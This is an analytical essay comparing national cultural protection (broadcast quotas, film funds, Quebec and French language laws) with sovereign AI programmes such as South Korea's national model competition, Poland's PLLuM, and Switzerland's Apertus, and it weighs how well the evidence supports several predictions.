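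The widest evidence on what audiences choose comes from Ferreira and Waldfogel's *Pop Internationalism* (2013), which uses pop charts from 1960 to 2007 in 22 countries that make up nearly all of the world's music market. It compares how often each country's artists charted at home and abroad with the size of that country's economy. Listeners strongly preferred music from their own country, and this preference grew sharply in the last decade of the data, even as the internet made foreign music easier to get. American music sold less abroad than the size of the American economy would suggest.

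Ferreira and Waldfogel say that radio quotas may explain part of this growth. They can't say how much, because their study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of quotas, and countries that adopted them may have differed in other ways. Evidence from France alone can't settle the question either, because its quota applied to the whole country at once, leaving no French stations outside it for comparison. The study still casts doubt on the original fear, since charts in countries without quotas weren't simply filling up with American songs.

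South Korea comes closer to an experiment, because it halved a quota. Until July 2006, each cinema screen had to show Korean films on 146 days a year, or 40% of the time. The government reduced this to 73 days, or 20%, before trade talks with the United States. Film makers expected disaster, and Korean films' share of admissions did fall at first, from 64% in 2006 to 50% in 2007 and 42% in 2008, according to the Korean Film Council. But the share was back above half by 2011 and reached almost 60% in 2013, with the smaller quota still in force.

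The cut probably didn't cause the fall. A quota only changes what cinemas show if they would otherwise show less than it requires. In 2006 Korean films were attracting 64% of the audience, so a 40% requirement gave cinemas little reason to change what they showed. In 1993, under the same 146-day quota, Korean films had taken only about 16% of admissions, so the quota coincided with both a very weak industry and a very strong one. Parc (2017), in *The effects of protection in cultural industries*, likewise concludes that Korea's import and screen quotas did little for its film industry. However, this evidence has no comparison group, and a quota could still protect the industry in a bad year, which is what its defenders wanted it for.

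Effects on production are the hardest to measure. Many participants in the CRTC's industry discussions said the four-part test had helped Canadian talent. They work in the industry that the quota protects, but they also know which artists got their first break on the radio. Quotas appear to change airtime reliably where they require more national content than audiences want. They may also help new artists get started, but they appear to do little to change what people choose when they have alternatives.

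### South Korea's rule of origin for AI

The precedent of broadcast quotas suggests that governments will likely certify a model's origin rather than its values, because values are hard to audit. People would first have to agree on which answers reflect national values, and the result would change with the choice of questions. Once those were settled, a regulator could estimate the share of such answers to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 1,000. To check a model's origin, an engineer can inspect its training records and parameters.

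South Korea's competition for a national model is the best test so far. The science ministry launched it in 2025 with five teams, which would receive computing power and face elimination in stages. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry defined the national model as a domestic model whose developers carried out everything from design to pre-training (the first pass over huge text collections), rather than a foreign model they had adjusted. The stated aims included reducing cultural dependence, but the definition did not cover a model's answers.

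On 15 January 2026 the ministry applied the rule and eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's best-known web portal. Venture Square reports that Naver was one of four teams that passed on performance, but the ministry found that its model didn't meet the standard of independence. Naver had taken its encoder, the component that turns images or sound into numbers a language model can process, from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry eliminated another team, NC AI, for its scores.

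Engineers can detect such borrowing by comparing parameters. If *a* and *b* are the lists of parameters in two encoders, their cosine similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 when the lists are proportional, and usually close to 0 when two developers have trained large components separately. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a similarity of 99.51%. The ministry could also learn of the borrowing from Naver's own technical report, which stated that it had used existing parameters.

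In the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using external encoders was common, but the ministry ruled out Naver's model because the company had left the borrowed parameters frozen instead of training them further. Naver explained afterwards that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model, but the evaluation was already over. Two other teams, Upstage and SK Telecom, also faced criticism over how they had credited other people's work. Experts judged this an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical one, and both teams advanced.

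A test of values would have worked quite differently. An encoder that processes photographs probably has little influence on a model's answers about filial duty or the ownership of Dokdo. And a team could pass the origin test with a model full of foreign assumptions. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by an American think tank, lists the training data of SK Telecom's first model as web pages, code, science texts, books, Korean documents and synthetic data, which is computer-generated text. If developers generate that text with a foreign model, the Korean model can pick up the foreign model's judgements even if it uses none of its parameters.

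The rule had critics in Korea too. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently, whoever trained it. Most governments seem to agree, since CNAS finds that most countries see sovereignty at this level as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. A strict Korean rule would disqualify all 14. But a test of control also depends on documents such as licences, and does not show an official how the model answers.

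After the dispute, Ryu promised to score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (Asia Business Daily) also reported that the ministry was considering graded points. This would bring the rule closer to Canada's points system for television, which lets a production qualify with some foreign staff.

The second evaluation, in August 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of ability), 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. No category was for values, but they could have affected the 10 points that ordinary citizens awarded. According to *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026), the ministry recruited 200 people to try the models, in proportion to the population by age and sex. They could have marked a model down because they found its advice too American, but also for reasons unrelated to values, such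 as slowness.

User ratings mattered a good deal. The startup Motif, which had joined to fill the vacant place, had the best benchmark score but came last. It finished 3.2 points behind LG AI Research, the lowest-placed team to survive, according to the scores published by 최, 안 and 서 (2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). Motif led LG by 4 points on benchmarks but trailed it by 2.4 on experts' assessments and 4.8 on users' ratings. In Lee (2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), the vice minister attributes the result to weaker usability and applicability and doesn't mention culture. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

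Some experts found even usability too vague a criterion. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), one professor says that a later round should measure it with reproducible figures, such as response times and running costs, instead of a vote based on impressions. Another wants the evaluation to consider how well a model fits Korea's language, culture, industry and security needs. If companies contest a score for usability, they would surely contest a score for how Korean a model is.

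The competition supports the prediction that states certify origin, but it gives weaker support to the proposed reason, that values are hard to audit. Ryu's own explanation was that teams should train their models themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". A government could make that argument for building skills at home even if it didn't care about values. The Korea Times (2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a national cybersecurity model, and this choice also suggests that the ministry wanted a strong domestic industry more than it distrusted Naver. The Canadian bonus point is better evidence for the audit explanation, because the Canadian regulator openly considered whether cultural content was too subjective to score.

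### Equivalents of a quota for chatbots

A content quota is a percentage of a total, such as the days in a cinema's year or the titles in a catalogue. A chatbot has no schedule to fill, and many of the questions it gets have nothing to do with any nation. For example, a rule that 35% of answers must be Canadian would make no sense for questions about algebra.

A government can still set a quota for the models in a service, like South Korea's 50% rule for its free public chatbot. A company could easily evade the quota in a familiar way, by offering two domestic models and two foreign ones and letting nearly everybody use the foreign pair. A rule based on the share of conversations would prevent this, but the company would have to send people to a model they might not want.

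For an AI model, being the default is the closest equivalent to good airtime. A state could require new phones, school computers or government websites to open with a national model unless the user picks another. Inspectors could check this quickly, and many people never change a default. Companies can also arrange defaults without a law. Upstage won praise in the August evaluation for putting its model into Daum, a Korean web portal whose visitors may use the model without choosing it.

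A regulator could also set a quota for sources. Chatbots that search the web often list the pages they used, and the regulator could require a share of those links, for questions about national affairs, to lead to national publishers. That share can be counted, but chatbot companies would probably evade the quota as radio stations did. A chatbot could add links to local newspapers beneath an answer that didn't draw on them, much as stations played Canadian songs after midnight. It could also cite the same two newspapers every time, and the regulator might then need something like the French rule on the ten most-played songs. Links also show more about where a fact came from than about why the model reached a judgement, so a chatbot could cite a Quebec newspaper on secularism and still treat the subject as a Californian would.

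Discoverability rules might transfer best to chatbots, because they concern recommendations, and people ask chatbots what to watch, read and listen to. The EU requires on-demand services to give European works prominence as well as 30% of the catalogue, since viewers may never find a film that is merely available. In Canada, the CRTC's May 2026 policy has the same aim for Canadian and Indigenous content. Applied to a chatbot, such a rule might require that a Canadian who asks for a good crime series gets at least one Canadian suggestion. A regulator could test this with a fixed set of requests, although the results would vary with the wording and with what the chatbot has stored about the user. The regulator already has a points test for deciding which series are Canadian.

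## Public funding of national culture and national models

A quota makes distributors carry national work, but someone still has to pay to make it. States usually fund it either by charging a levy on the companies that show films and programmes and passing the proceeds to producers, or by giving producers grants from the general budget, where film funding competes with spending on hospitals and roads.

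### How France and Denmark pay for films

In France, a levy of just under 11% of the price of every cinema ticket goes to the Centre national du cinéma et de l'image animée (CNC), a public agency. Television channels and streaming services also pay it a share of their revenue. Cinemas owe the levy whatever they show, so the CNC has more money for French films when foreign films, such as American blockbusters, do well. Canada's 15% payment from streaming services is also a levy.

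The CNC gives out part of the money automatically. Producers earn credit in proportion to their films' ticket sales and can spend it only on making another film. Suppose that tickets cost €10, the levy is 10% and the credit equals the levy. A French comedy that sells a million tickets brings the fund €1 million, and its producer gets a credit for the same amount. An American film that sells three million tickets brings in €3 million, and its studio gets nothing. The CNC can spend that €3 million on films picked by a committee of film professionals, a system that has existed since 1959. They read scripts and advance money to the producers of those they like. The producers repay it out of the film's earnings, but most films never earn enough.

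Denmark relies mainly on grants. The political parties agree on a film budget for several years at a time, and the Danish Film Institute spends it. The institute appoints commissioners for limited terms to choose some projects for their artistic merit. A separate scheme supports films that look likely to draw a large audience. A new government can cut a grant, but a levy isn't entirely safe either, since French governments have sometimes taken money from the CNC's reserves.

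French film output grew from under 150 films a year in the mid-1990s to about 300 in 2019, but the audience did not grow to match. French films have taken between about a third and 45% of admissions in most years since 2001, with no clear upward trend. The national audit office has criticised the number of supported films that hardly anyone sees. Still, a third is a high share for Europe, and it might have been lower without the fund. In the simulation by Ferreira and colleagues, ending subsidies left European viewers worse off, which also suggests that the money does some good.

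French film exports are uneven. In 2014, Luc Besson's *Lucy*, a thriller with an American star and English dialogue, accounted for nearly half of all tickets sold abroad for French films.

### What film funding predicts for AI

States will probably subsidise national models more often than they ban foreign ones, because a subsidy pleases the organised producers who get it and spreads the cost thinly over all taxpayers. A ban annoys everyone who liked the foreign product, and in AI many of those people need it for work.

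Much of the public money for national models is likely to go to producers and hardware. Film funds mostly pay for production, because producers lobby for it and officials can count the films. Computers are even easier to count, and a minister can open a data centre even if no one trains a good model there.

Many of the funded models will probably also have few users. In France, extra funding increased the number of films more reliably than the number of viewers, even though automatic support pays more for films that more people see. A grant to build a language model usually doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

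### Where the money for sovereign AI goes

The American think tank CNAS has published the most complete count of these projects. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty percent of the countries back only one project.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if a government has committed to it in a document, such as a law or a contract, and contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time. The project must aim to protect security, the economy or culture. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes the United States and China, projects from before December 2022 and most purchases of ready-made commercial AI.

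The index also leaves out regulation that comes without investment, so it can't show that subsidies outnumber prohibitions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a partial count of restrictions. By 2024, governments had adopted 321 measures that require some data to stay in the country or restrict its transfer abroad. Restrictions on data are therefore very common, but they generally leave foreign chatbots available. Outright bans on foreign models seem much rarer, and several of the best-known ones, such as the bans on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on officials' devices, were imposed for security or privacy reasons. The first prediction looks right for models, but nobody has published a count of bans to compare with the 184 projects.

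The evidence on hardware is much clearer:

| Type of project | Share of all 184 projects | Share of the 41 new projects, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers | 59% | 80% |
| Models | 32% | not given |
| Data, such as national text collections | 9% | 5% |

A project can fall under more than one type. The table probably understates hardware's share of the money, because hardware projects can be very expensive. CNAS gives the budget of one computing cluster in Abu Dhabi as $3.54 billion.

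The comparison with film is imperfect. A French producer has to spend the CNC's credit on another film, which keeps most of the money in the French industry, whereas much of the money for sovereign AI goes to foreign suppliers. CNAS finds chips from the American company Nvidia in 45% of infrastructure projects. A supercomputer isn't necessarily a cultural project either, since the Swiss one that trained a national model also runs weather and climate simulations.

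Only one in five of the governments in the index backs a project with an explicit data component. This is odd if culture is the main motive, because digitising a national library costs far less than building a data centre, and foreign models could also be trained on the result. The reason may be that archives have weaker lobbies than chip buyers.

Most model projects that name a base model started from a foreign one with open weights, most often Meta's Llama (14 of 25). CNAS also reports that about 40% of all model projects now train from scratch, although its own index lists 21 out of about 63, or about a third. CNAS attributes the growth to governments' fear that foreign providers may cut them off.

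### Poland's PLLuM, from grant to app

Poland adapted foreign models to make the Polish Large Language Model (PLLuM). The Ministry of Digital Affairs ordered PLLuM, supervises the work and owns the results. Six universities and research institutes built the first version. OPI PIB's *PLLuM*, an account by one of the institutes involved, gives the cost as 14.5 million złoty by February 2025, with another 19 million to come, or roughly $9 million in all. The ministry is also a main customer, so it did not need to show demand from anyone else to justify the grant.

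Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists Llama 3.1 as the base of one PLLuM model and a model by the French company Mistral as the base of another. The Polish team tuned its models on tens of thousands of prompts and suitable answers that more than fifty experts helped prepare. According to NASK's *Supporting Public Administration*, the second grant was for developing models and trying them out in government offices. It paid for 11 more models, which can write more than 20 types of official document, according to the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*.

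After the ministry presented PLLuM in February 2025, people could use it on a website or download it. Deputy minister Standerski (2026) told parliament that an assistant based on it went live on 31 December in mObywatel, the state's app for identity documents and public services. The OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) reports 600,000 uses in the first two months. In another letter to parliament, Standerski (2026) said the app had 11 million users in mid-January, so there was about one use for every 18 users. Fewer than 600,000 people probably used the assistant, since repeat users are counted more than once.

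Users who left feedback approved of 62% of the assistant's individual answers, but they rated 44% of whole conversations good or very good and 44% bad or very bad. Part of the problem was that many of the government's own documents were out of date or in inconsistent formats, so the team limited the assistant to sources that the digital ministry controls.

The designers also stopped the assistant from giving opinions or advice that calls for judgement. It can explain how to register a birth, but a Pole who wants advice about a family quarrel has to ask elsewhere, for example ChatGPT. This restriction is sensible for a government help desk, but it means that PLLuM's most prominent public use hardly involves values.

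### Switzerland's Apertus, from supercomputer to users

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, gives several reasons in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*: the law requires transparency about training data, researchers can concentrate on local needs and values, and students learn how to build a model by working on one.

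Switzerland funded Apertus through its universities, as part of a larger research programme. The ETH Board, which oversees the country's two federal institutes of technology, announced 20 million Swiss francs for the whole programme for 2025 to 2028 in *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The programme also received 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Training the largest Apertus model took more than 6 million GPU hours over about three months, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the computing time for that model alone would be worth over $12 million.

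The team built a model whose training data anyone can inspect. They left out text from sites that had opted out of AI training, which removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. They also wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which The Decoder says draws on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building.

But foreign models probably helped shape what counts as a Swiss answer for Apertus. Schlag explains that no people gave direct feedback on its behaviour during training. Instead, other strong open-weight models evaluated its answers against the charter, and the open-weight developers on Schlag's list are Chinese, American and French.

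Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports over four million downloads of Apertus by September 2026 and at least 70 outside deployments that the team knows of. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model many times without running it, and a single copy can serve many people. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, told the Swiss company ti&m that the team can't fully track how people use an open model.

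Liip, a Zurich agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city, provides one of the few counts of actual conversations. The chatbot's main version is based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and another version is based on Apertus. In eight months, people had more than 39,000 conversations with the main version and 3,400, or about 14 a day, with the Apertus version. Visitors weren't choosing freely between the two, because the versions have separate addresses and the OpenAI one is the main site. The quality scores are a better comparison. Both models gave an acceptable answer about four times in five, but Liip rated 72% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as good, compared with 55% of those from Apertus.

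Better evidence may come from Apertus's partnership with the Swiss company Proton. ICTjournal's *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026) reports that users of Proton's assistant, Lumo, can volunteer feedback to the Apertus researchers.

No published figure shows how many people regularly use Apertus or PLLuM. By comparison, nearly 23 million South Koreans used ChatGPT in a single month. The prediction of few users therefore looks right for these two models, although two cases can't settle it for about 63 projects. Spending also fits the prediction. *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), by Public AI, a non-profit that offers Apertus to the public, mentions 115,000 GPU hours set aside for running the model at launch, less than 2% of what the largest training run used. Other companies also host Apertus, but the state paid mainly for making it.

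### What a weaker model is good for

National models trained from scratch are well behind the leading models. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. Jaggi's estimate for fully open models in general, given to ti&m, adds up to well under a year. The engineer's figure fits Liip's results better, since a cheap model from 2024 gave better answers than Apertus.

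Such models can still be useful for some narrow jobs that don't need a leading model. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates confidential documents between languages that include Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian. Its staff may have to remove names and other personal details by hand before putting such a document into an online translator. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a replacement that runs in the canton's own data centre and uses the smaller Apertus model. About 100 employees were to test it first.

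In tests run by Artificialy, which also built the tool, the adapted Apertus model scored 94% on translation, against 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. Before the extra training, Apertus scored 90%, slightly below Llama Scout, and the same training might have improved Llama Scout as well, so the result doesn't show that Apertus is the better base. Still, the tests show that a small national model can be good enough for a real job.

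Other users have similarly specific needs. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) describes a Basel newsroom that uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

These cases show that national models can be useful, but they offer little support for the cultural argument. Ticino wanted confidentiality, good translation and training data with a clean legal record. Unlike a film fund, which succeeds when people watch its films, Apertus can succeed in a migration office without influencing what anyone in Ticino thinks.

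### What a foreign base leaves in place

A Polish model built on Llama can serve some of the purposes of having a Polish model. Adaptation can improve the model's grammar, add local facts and official vocabulary, and change which answers it tends to give. A government can also run the adapted model on its own machines, where the original developer can neither read the conversations nor switch the model off.

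Adapting a base model doesn't reveal to a government what the model had already learned. Meta does not publish Llama's full training data, so Polish engineers can test only for biases they suspect. Further training may also leave old assumptions in place on subjects it doesn't cover. If the Polish examples deal with tax forms and grammar, the model's answers about marriage will probably still reflect its original training.

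Adapting an open model also does not guarantee access to a newer version. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post on the blog consensusdrift by a co-author of the CNAS index, notes that Meta considered its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. If both companies stopped publishing weights, Poland could keep its present models, but those models would fall further behind each year. Poland could also change suppliers. Chinese base models were largely absent from national projects before 2025, and CNAS now finds them in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Kazakhstan.

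Countries that train models from scratch can give other countries more models to choose from. According to consensusdrift, 43 of the 50 model projects in the index in January 2026 had released their weights in some form or planned to. Releasing weights has a benefit like the one Rauch and Trindade saw in distinctive films, whose ideas foreign film makers can use without paying. Singapore's SEA-LION project has built one version of its model on Apertus. Its developers still depend on a foreign model, but Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that they chose Apertus because researchers can find out exactly what data went into it.

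## Language laws and language models

Language laws govern the words that shops, employers and schools use, while radio quotas affect which songs a station plays. Because chatbots produce words, language laws are a close precedent for rules about them. Two of the best-known examples protect French: Quebec's Charter of the French Language of 1977, often called Bill 101, and France's Toubon law of 1994, named after the culture minister at the time.

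### What the laws require

| Area | Quebec | France |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Children in publicly funded schools study in French, unless a parent had most of their primary schooling in English in Canada | French is the language of teaching, with exceptions such as foreign-language lessons |
| Signs and labels | French must clearly predominate on commercial signs and appear on labels | Product descriptions, instructions, guarantees and invoices need French |
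| Work | Firms with 25 or more employees must register with the language office and work towards general use of French | Employment contracts and the documents employees need must be in French |
| Public services | The government works mainly in French | French is the language of public services |
| Vocabulary | The language office recommends French terms | Public bodies must use official French terms |

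The Gouvernement du Québec's *Politique linguistique de l'État* (2025) describes the Charter of the French Language as the first Quebec law to proclaim a fundamental right to work, study and get services in French. Quebec has since tightened the Charter. Fasken notes that its rule for firms used to apply only to those with 50 or more employees.

Official vocabulary gives people a French word, such as *courriel* for email, before they get used to an English one. Quebec's language office issued an updated French vocabulary for AI on 7 May 2026, according to Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026).

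Enforcement varies. Éducaloi's *The French Language in Quebec* reports that the Quebec office received more than 10,000 complaints in 2024–2025, nearly half of them about service in French. In France, the deputy Jacques Desallangre objected in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 92714* that the authorities too seldom applied the Toubon law and had no inspectors dedicated to it.

### Where the courts drew the line

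Quebec's Charter originally required commercial signs to be in French only. Retailers challenged the rule in 1984, and the Supreme Court of Canada sided with them in *Ford c. Québec (Procureur général)* (1988). The court held that freedom of expression includes the choice of language, because language colours the meaning of what people say and helps them express who they are. It also held that the freedom covers advertising, because advertising helps customers make informed choices.

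A government can still limit a freedom if it has a good enough reason. The court accepted that the survival of French was a serious concern and that signs in French would help. But Quebec had not shown that it needed to ban other languages. It could have required signs to include French, or even to display it much more prominently than other languages.

Quebec responded by invoking the notwithstanding clause (Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages, *The Supreme Court of Canada declares void Quebec's provisions on French-only signage*). The clause lets a legislature override some constitutional rights for five years at a time. In 1993 Quebec changed the law to allow other languages on signs as long as French predominates, much as the court had suggested.

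The French case concerned a law Parliament had passed to forbid foreign terms in advertising, broadcasting and many workplace documents wherever an official French equivalent existed. An advertiser would have had to write *logiciel* instead of "software". Opposition deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect.

In *94-345 DC* (1994), France's Constitutional Council ruled that the state could require the use of French, since the constitution makes it the language of the Republic and the law allowed translations. The state could also impose official terms on public bodies and on private organisations providing a public service. But it could not impose them on broadcasters or other private speakers, because free expression includes people's right to choose the words they find most fitting. The Council also noted that a living language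 grows partly by borrowing.

The Council also struck down a rule that tied public research grants to publishing in French or paying for a translation. The minister could grant exemptions, but the Council thought this did too little to protect researchers' freedom. A government that funds a university to build a model could face a similar objection if it tried to dictate what the researchers publish.

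Both rulings allow a state to require that its own language be available. By analogy, a law requiring a chatbot to answer in French would probably be upheld, but a law forbidding it to answer in English might not be. Value tuning is more like requiring official vocabulary, because the state would be prescribing the content of answers. On the Council's reasoning, France could dictate what the assistant on a tax office's website says but would struggle to do the same for a private company's chatbot.

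The analogy is uncertain because neither court considered text that no person had written. A chatbot may have no freedom of expression. But the Supreme Court of Canada held that commercial expression deserves protection partly for the sake of the people who receive it, and a chatbot's users could argue the same about its output.

### What Quebec's law changed

Bill 101 had its clearest effect on schools. In the early 1970s, only about 15% of pupils whose first language was neither French nor English attended French schools. By the mid-2010s, about 90% did. Much of this increase happened because the law took away most of these families' right to choose a publicly funded English school. A 1974 law that had already restricted access to English schools also contributed, as did Quebec's later decision to choose more immigrants who spoke French.

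Effects on the language people use are harder to establish. According to the census, the share of Quebecers with English as their first language fell from about 13% in 1971 to 8% in 2001. The share of these English speakers who could also speak French rose from about 37% in 1971 to 67% in 2021. Both changes are in the direction the law intended, but migration contributed to them too. Between 1976 and 1981, about 106,000 more English speakers left Quebec for other provinces than arrived from them.

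A hypothetical town shows how much difference this can make. Suppose it has 800 French speakers and 200 English speakers, and 74 of the English speakers (37%) also speak French. If 50 of those who speak only English move to Toronto, the share of French speakers rises from 80% to 84%, and the share of English speakers who know French rises from 37% to 49%, even though nobody has learned any French.

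The law may have caused some of the migration, so subtracting migration from the figures wouldn't solve the problem. LawNow notes that Bill 101 arguably sped up the departure of English speakers and companies. But Quebec had already lost a net total of about 52,000 English speakers between 1971 and 1976, before the law. Fear of Quebec's independence and the westward shift of business probably drove many departures as well.

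The share of Quebecers who speak mainly French at home fell from 79.0% in 2016 to 77.5% in 2021, largely because of immigration. Children who attend French schools can still speak another language, such as Spanish, at home. Schooling doesn't determine musical taste either. L'Écho de Laval's *Québec a besoin de sa propre stratégie sur l'IA, conclut un comité* (2026) reports that only 8.5% of the 10,000 most-played songs in Quebec in 2023 were in French.

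### Why models are weaker in small languages

Language models perform worst in languages with little text online. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* puts the combined share of Indian languages in the training data of large mainstream models at about 0.01%. For Param 1, a model backed by the Indian government, developers raised that share to 25%.

A model also has to split text into pieces, called tokens, before processing it. Developers choose the tokens by counting which sequences of letters are most common in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get a token each, while an Icelandic word may break into five or six. Someone writing in Icelandic then pays more, waits longer and can fit less text into a conversation. Icelandic grammar adds to the problem because a noun such as *hestur* (horse) changes form with its case, its number and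 whether it means "a horse" or "the horse", so each form appears less often in the training text than "horse" does.

Post-training adds a third difficulty, because it is easier for a developer to hire thousands of English speakers to judge answers than to hire a few dozen good writers of Icelandic. Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but that model may also be weak in Icelandic.

In *Artificial Intelligence and International Cultural Relations*, Kulesz warns that such imbalances could threaten the survival of languages with little digital text. People might switch to English if they get worse answers in their own language.

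Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, asked a foreign company, OpenAI, for help. Its president led a delegation that met the company in 2022, and OpenAI announced a partnership when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI, 40 volunteers gave the model prompts, chose the best of four answers and corrected that answer. The Icelandic language company Miðeind, which took part, had earlier tried training GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes after the volunteers' work.

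Singapore instead built models that its neighbours could reuse. It launched SEA-LION in December 2023 after identifying a "strategic need" for its own capabilities, as quoted in Fulcrum. The first version used a set of tokens designed for Southeast Asian languages, while later versions adapt existing models. Fulcrum reports that SEA-LION does well against the major models in tests of the region's languages. Iceland's approach was much cheaper and reached people through a product they already used, but OpenAI decides how much to prioritise Icelandic in the next version.

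Leading models have since closed much of the gap. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a broad multiple-choice exam in 2023, it scored 85.5% in English, 76.5% in Icelandic and 62% in Telugu. Telugu has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic, so a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its score. On a similar exam in August 2025, GPT-5 scored about 90% in French, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. The two exams used different translations, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and newer models are probably better.

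Tokenization has improved too. In an example OpenAI published with GPT-4o in 2024, the new tokenizer reduced a short Gujarati passage from 145 tokens to 33, and the English version from 27 to 24. The passage had needed more than five times as many tokens in Gujarati as in English, and now needed about 1.4 times as many.

These results measure comprehension more than writing quality. In Communications of the ACM, the linguist Emily Bender observes that text can look authentic to an outsider while a native speaker notices something wrong. The exam is also a translation of an American one, with questions on American law and history, so a model can score well in Yoruba by knowing about the United States Constitution.

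### Language duties on AI services

The history of language law suggests that the first binding cultural demands on AI services will concern language. Language requirements are easy to defend because courts have already accepted them and foreign companies can comply. They are also easy to test, since an inspector can ask a chatbot a question in French and see whether it replies in French.

Comparing quality takes only a little more work. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 90% of questions well in English but only 80% in French. An inspector who tried 200 questions in each language would usually detect the difference, and nobody would have to decide what Quebecers should believe.

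Quebec already has duties of this kind, and a 2022 reform made some of the Charter's digital protections more explicit. *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company selling through a website or digital interface must offer a French version on terms at least as good as those for other languages. According to Éducaloi, a business must also reply in French to a customer who posts a comment in French. These rules seem to cover a shop's chatbot, but it is less clear how they would apply to every answer from a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

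Public purchasing rules show the same pattern. A guide from the Gouvernement du Québec requires the software its administration uses to be available and updated in French. If a product has no French version, officials must try to buy an equivalent that does. The province's separate instructions for public bodies that use generative AI focus mainly on security, privacy and keeping data in Quebec or in places with equivalent legal protection (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, *Guide d'application des mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, 2025). Officials may see little need to ask for French from models that already write it well.

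Quebec's newest cultural law, the discoverability law of December 2025, does not so far cover chatbots. It covers music and video platforms and the makers of connected televisions, according to a Quebec government information sheet. Regulations have yet to set its main requirements, including how much French-language content platforms must offer. Beaudoin and colleagues, who advise the culture minister, suggest including a chapter on the digital environment in any future rewrite of the Charter. They also fear that trade talks with the United States could hurt French.

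The prediction therefore holds in Quebec, but mostly because its general language law predates chatbots. This is weaker support than a new AI law would be. Japan's preference for domestic models is closer to a new demand, but it isn't only about language.

China's rules contradict the prediction. China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, and Russia's 2026 law also includes requirements about values. Language requirements probably come first only where courts or voters would resist official control of a model's output. Governments that already control the media can start with requirements about values.

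Even in democracies, the duties may be strictest where they are needed least. A company can satisfy Quebec at little cost because its model already writes good French. If Iceland imposed a demanding standard, the company might leave rather than do the work for so few customers. A small country therefore has good reason to offer volunteers before it threatens fines. Enforcement can also be awkward for a government that doesn't meet its own standards. In May 2026, Quebec's French-language commissioner found that seven major provincial agencies still generally offered their websites in English as well as French, despite stricter rules, according to paNOW's *Too much English on Quebec government websites, says French-language commissioner* (2026).

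### From a shared language to shared values

A government that gets a model to work in the national language may hope that the model's answers will also reflect national values. The hope has some basis, since more Icelandic text should teach a model something about how Icelanders think. The Supreme Court of Canada made a related point when it described language as a way for a people to express its cultural identity.

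But people who share a language can disagree about almost everything else. Quebec bars many public-school teachers from wearing religious symbols at work, and Quebecers argue about the ban in French. French is also an official language in countries with very different histories. In Communications of the ACM, Fabro Steibel, who directs a Brazilian technology institute, gives the example of a user in Senegal, whose country a leading model may present through French and "the lens of colonial history". The user gets fluent answers in Senegal's official language, but they reflect an outsider's view of the country.

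A model can also carry judgements from one language into another. If developers train it mostly on English examples of good advice, it may learn to put personal independence first and then do so in every language. An Icelandic user who asks about caring for an ageing parent could get advice in perfect Icelandic that reflects Californian priorities. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing a model's answers with those of the people it is meant to represent.

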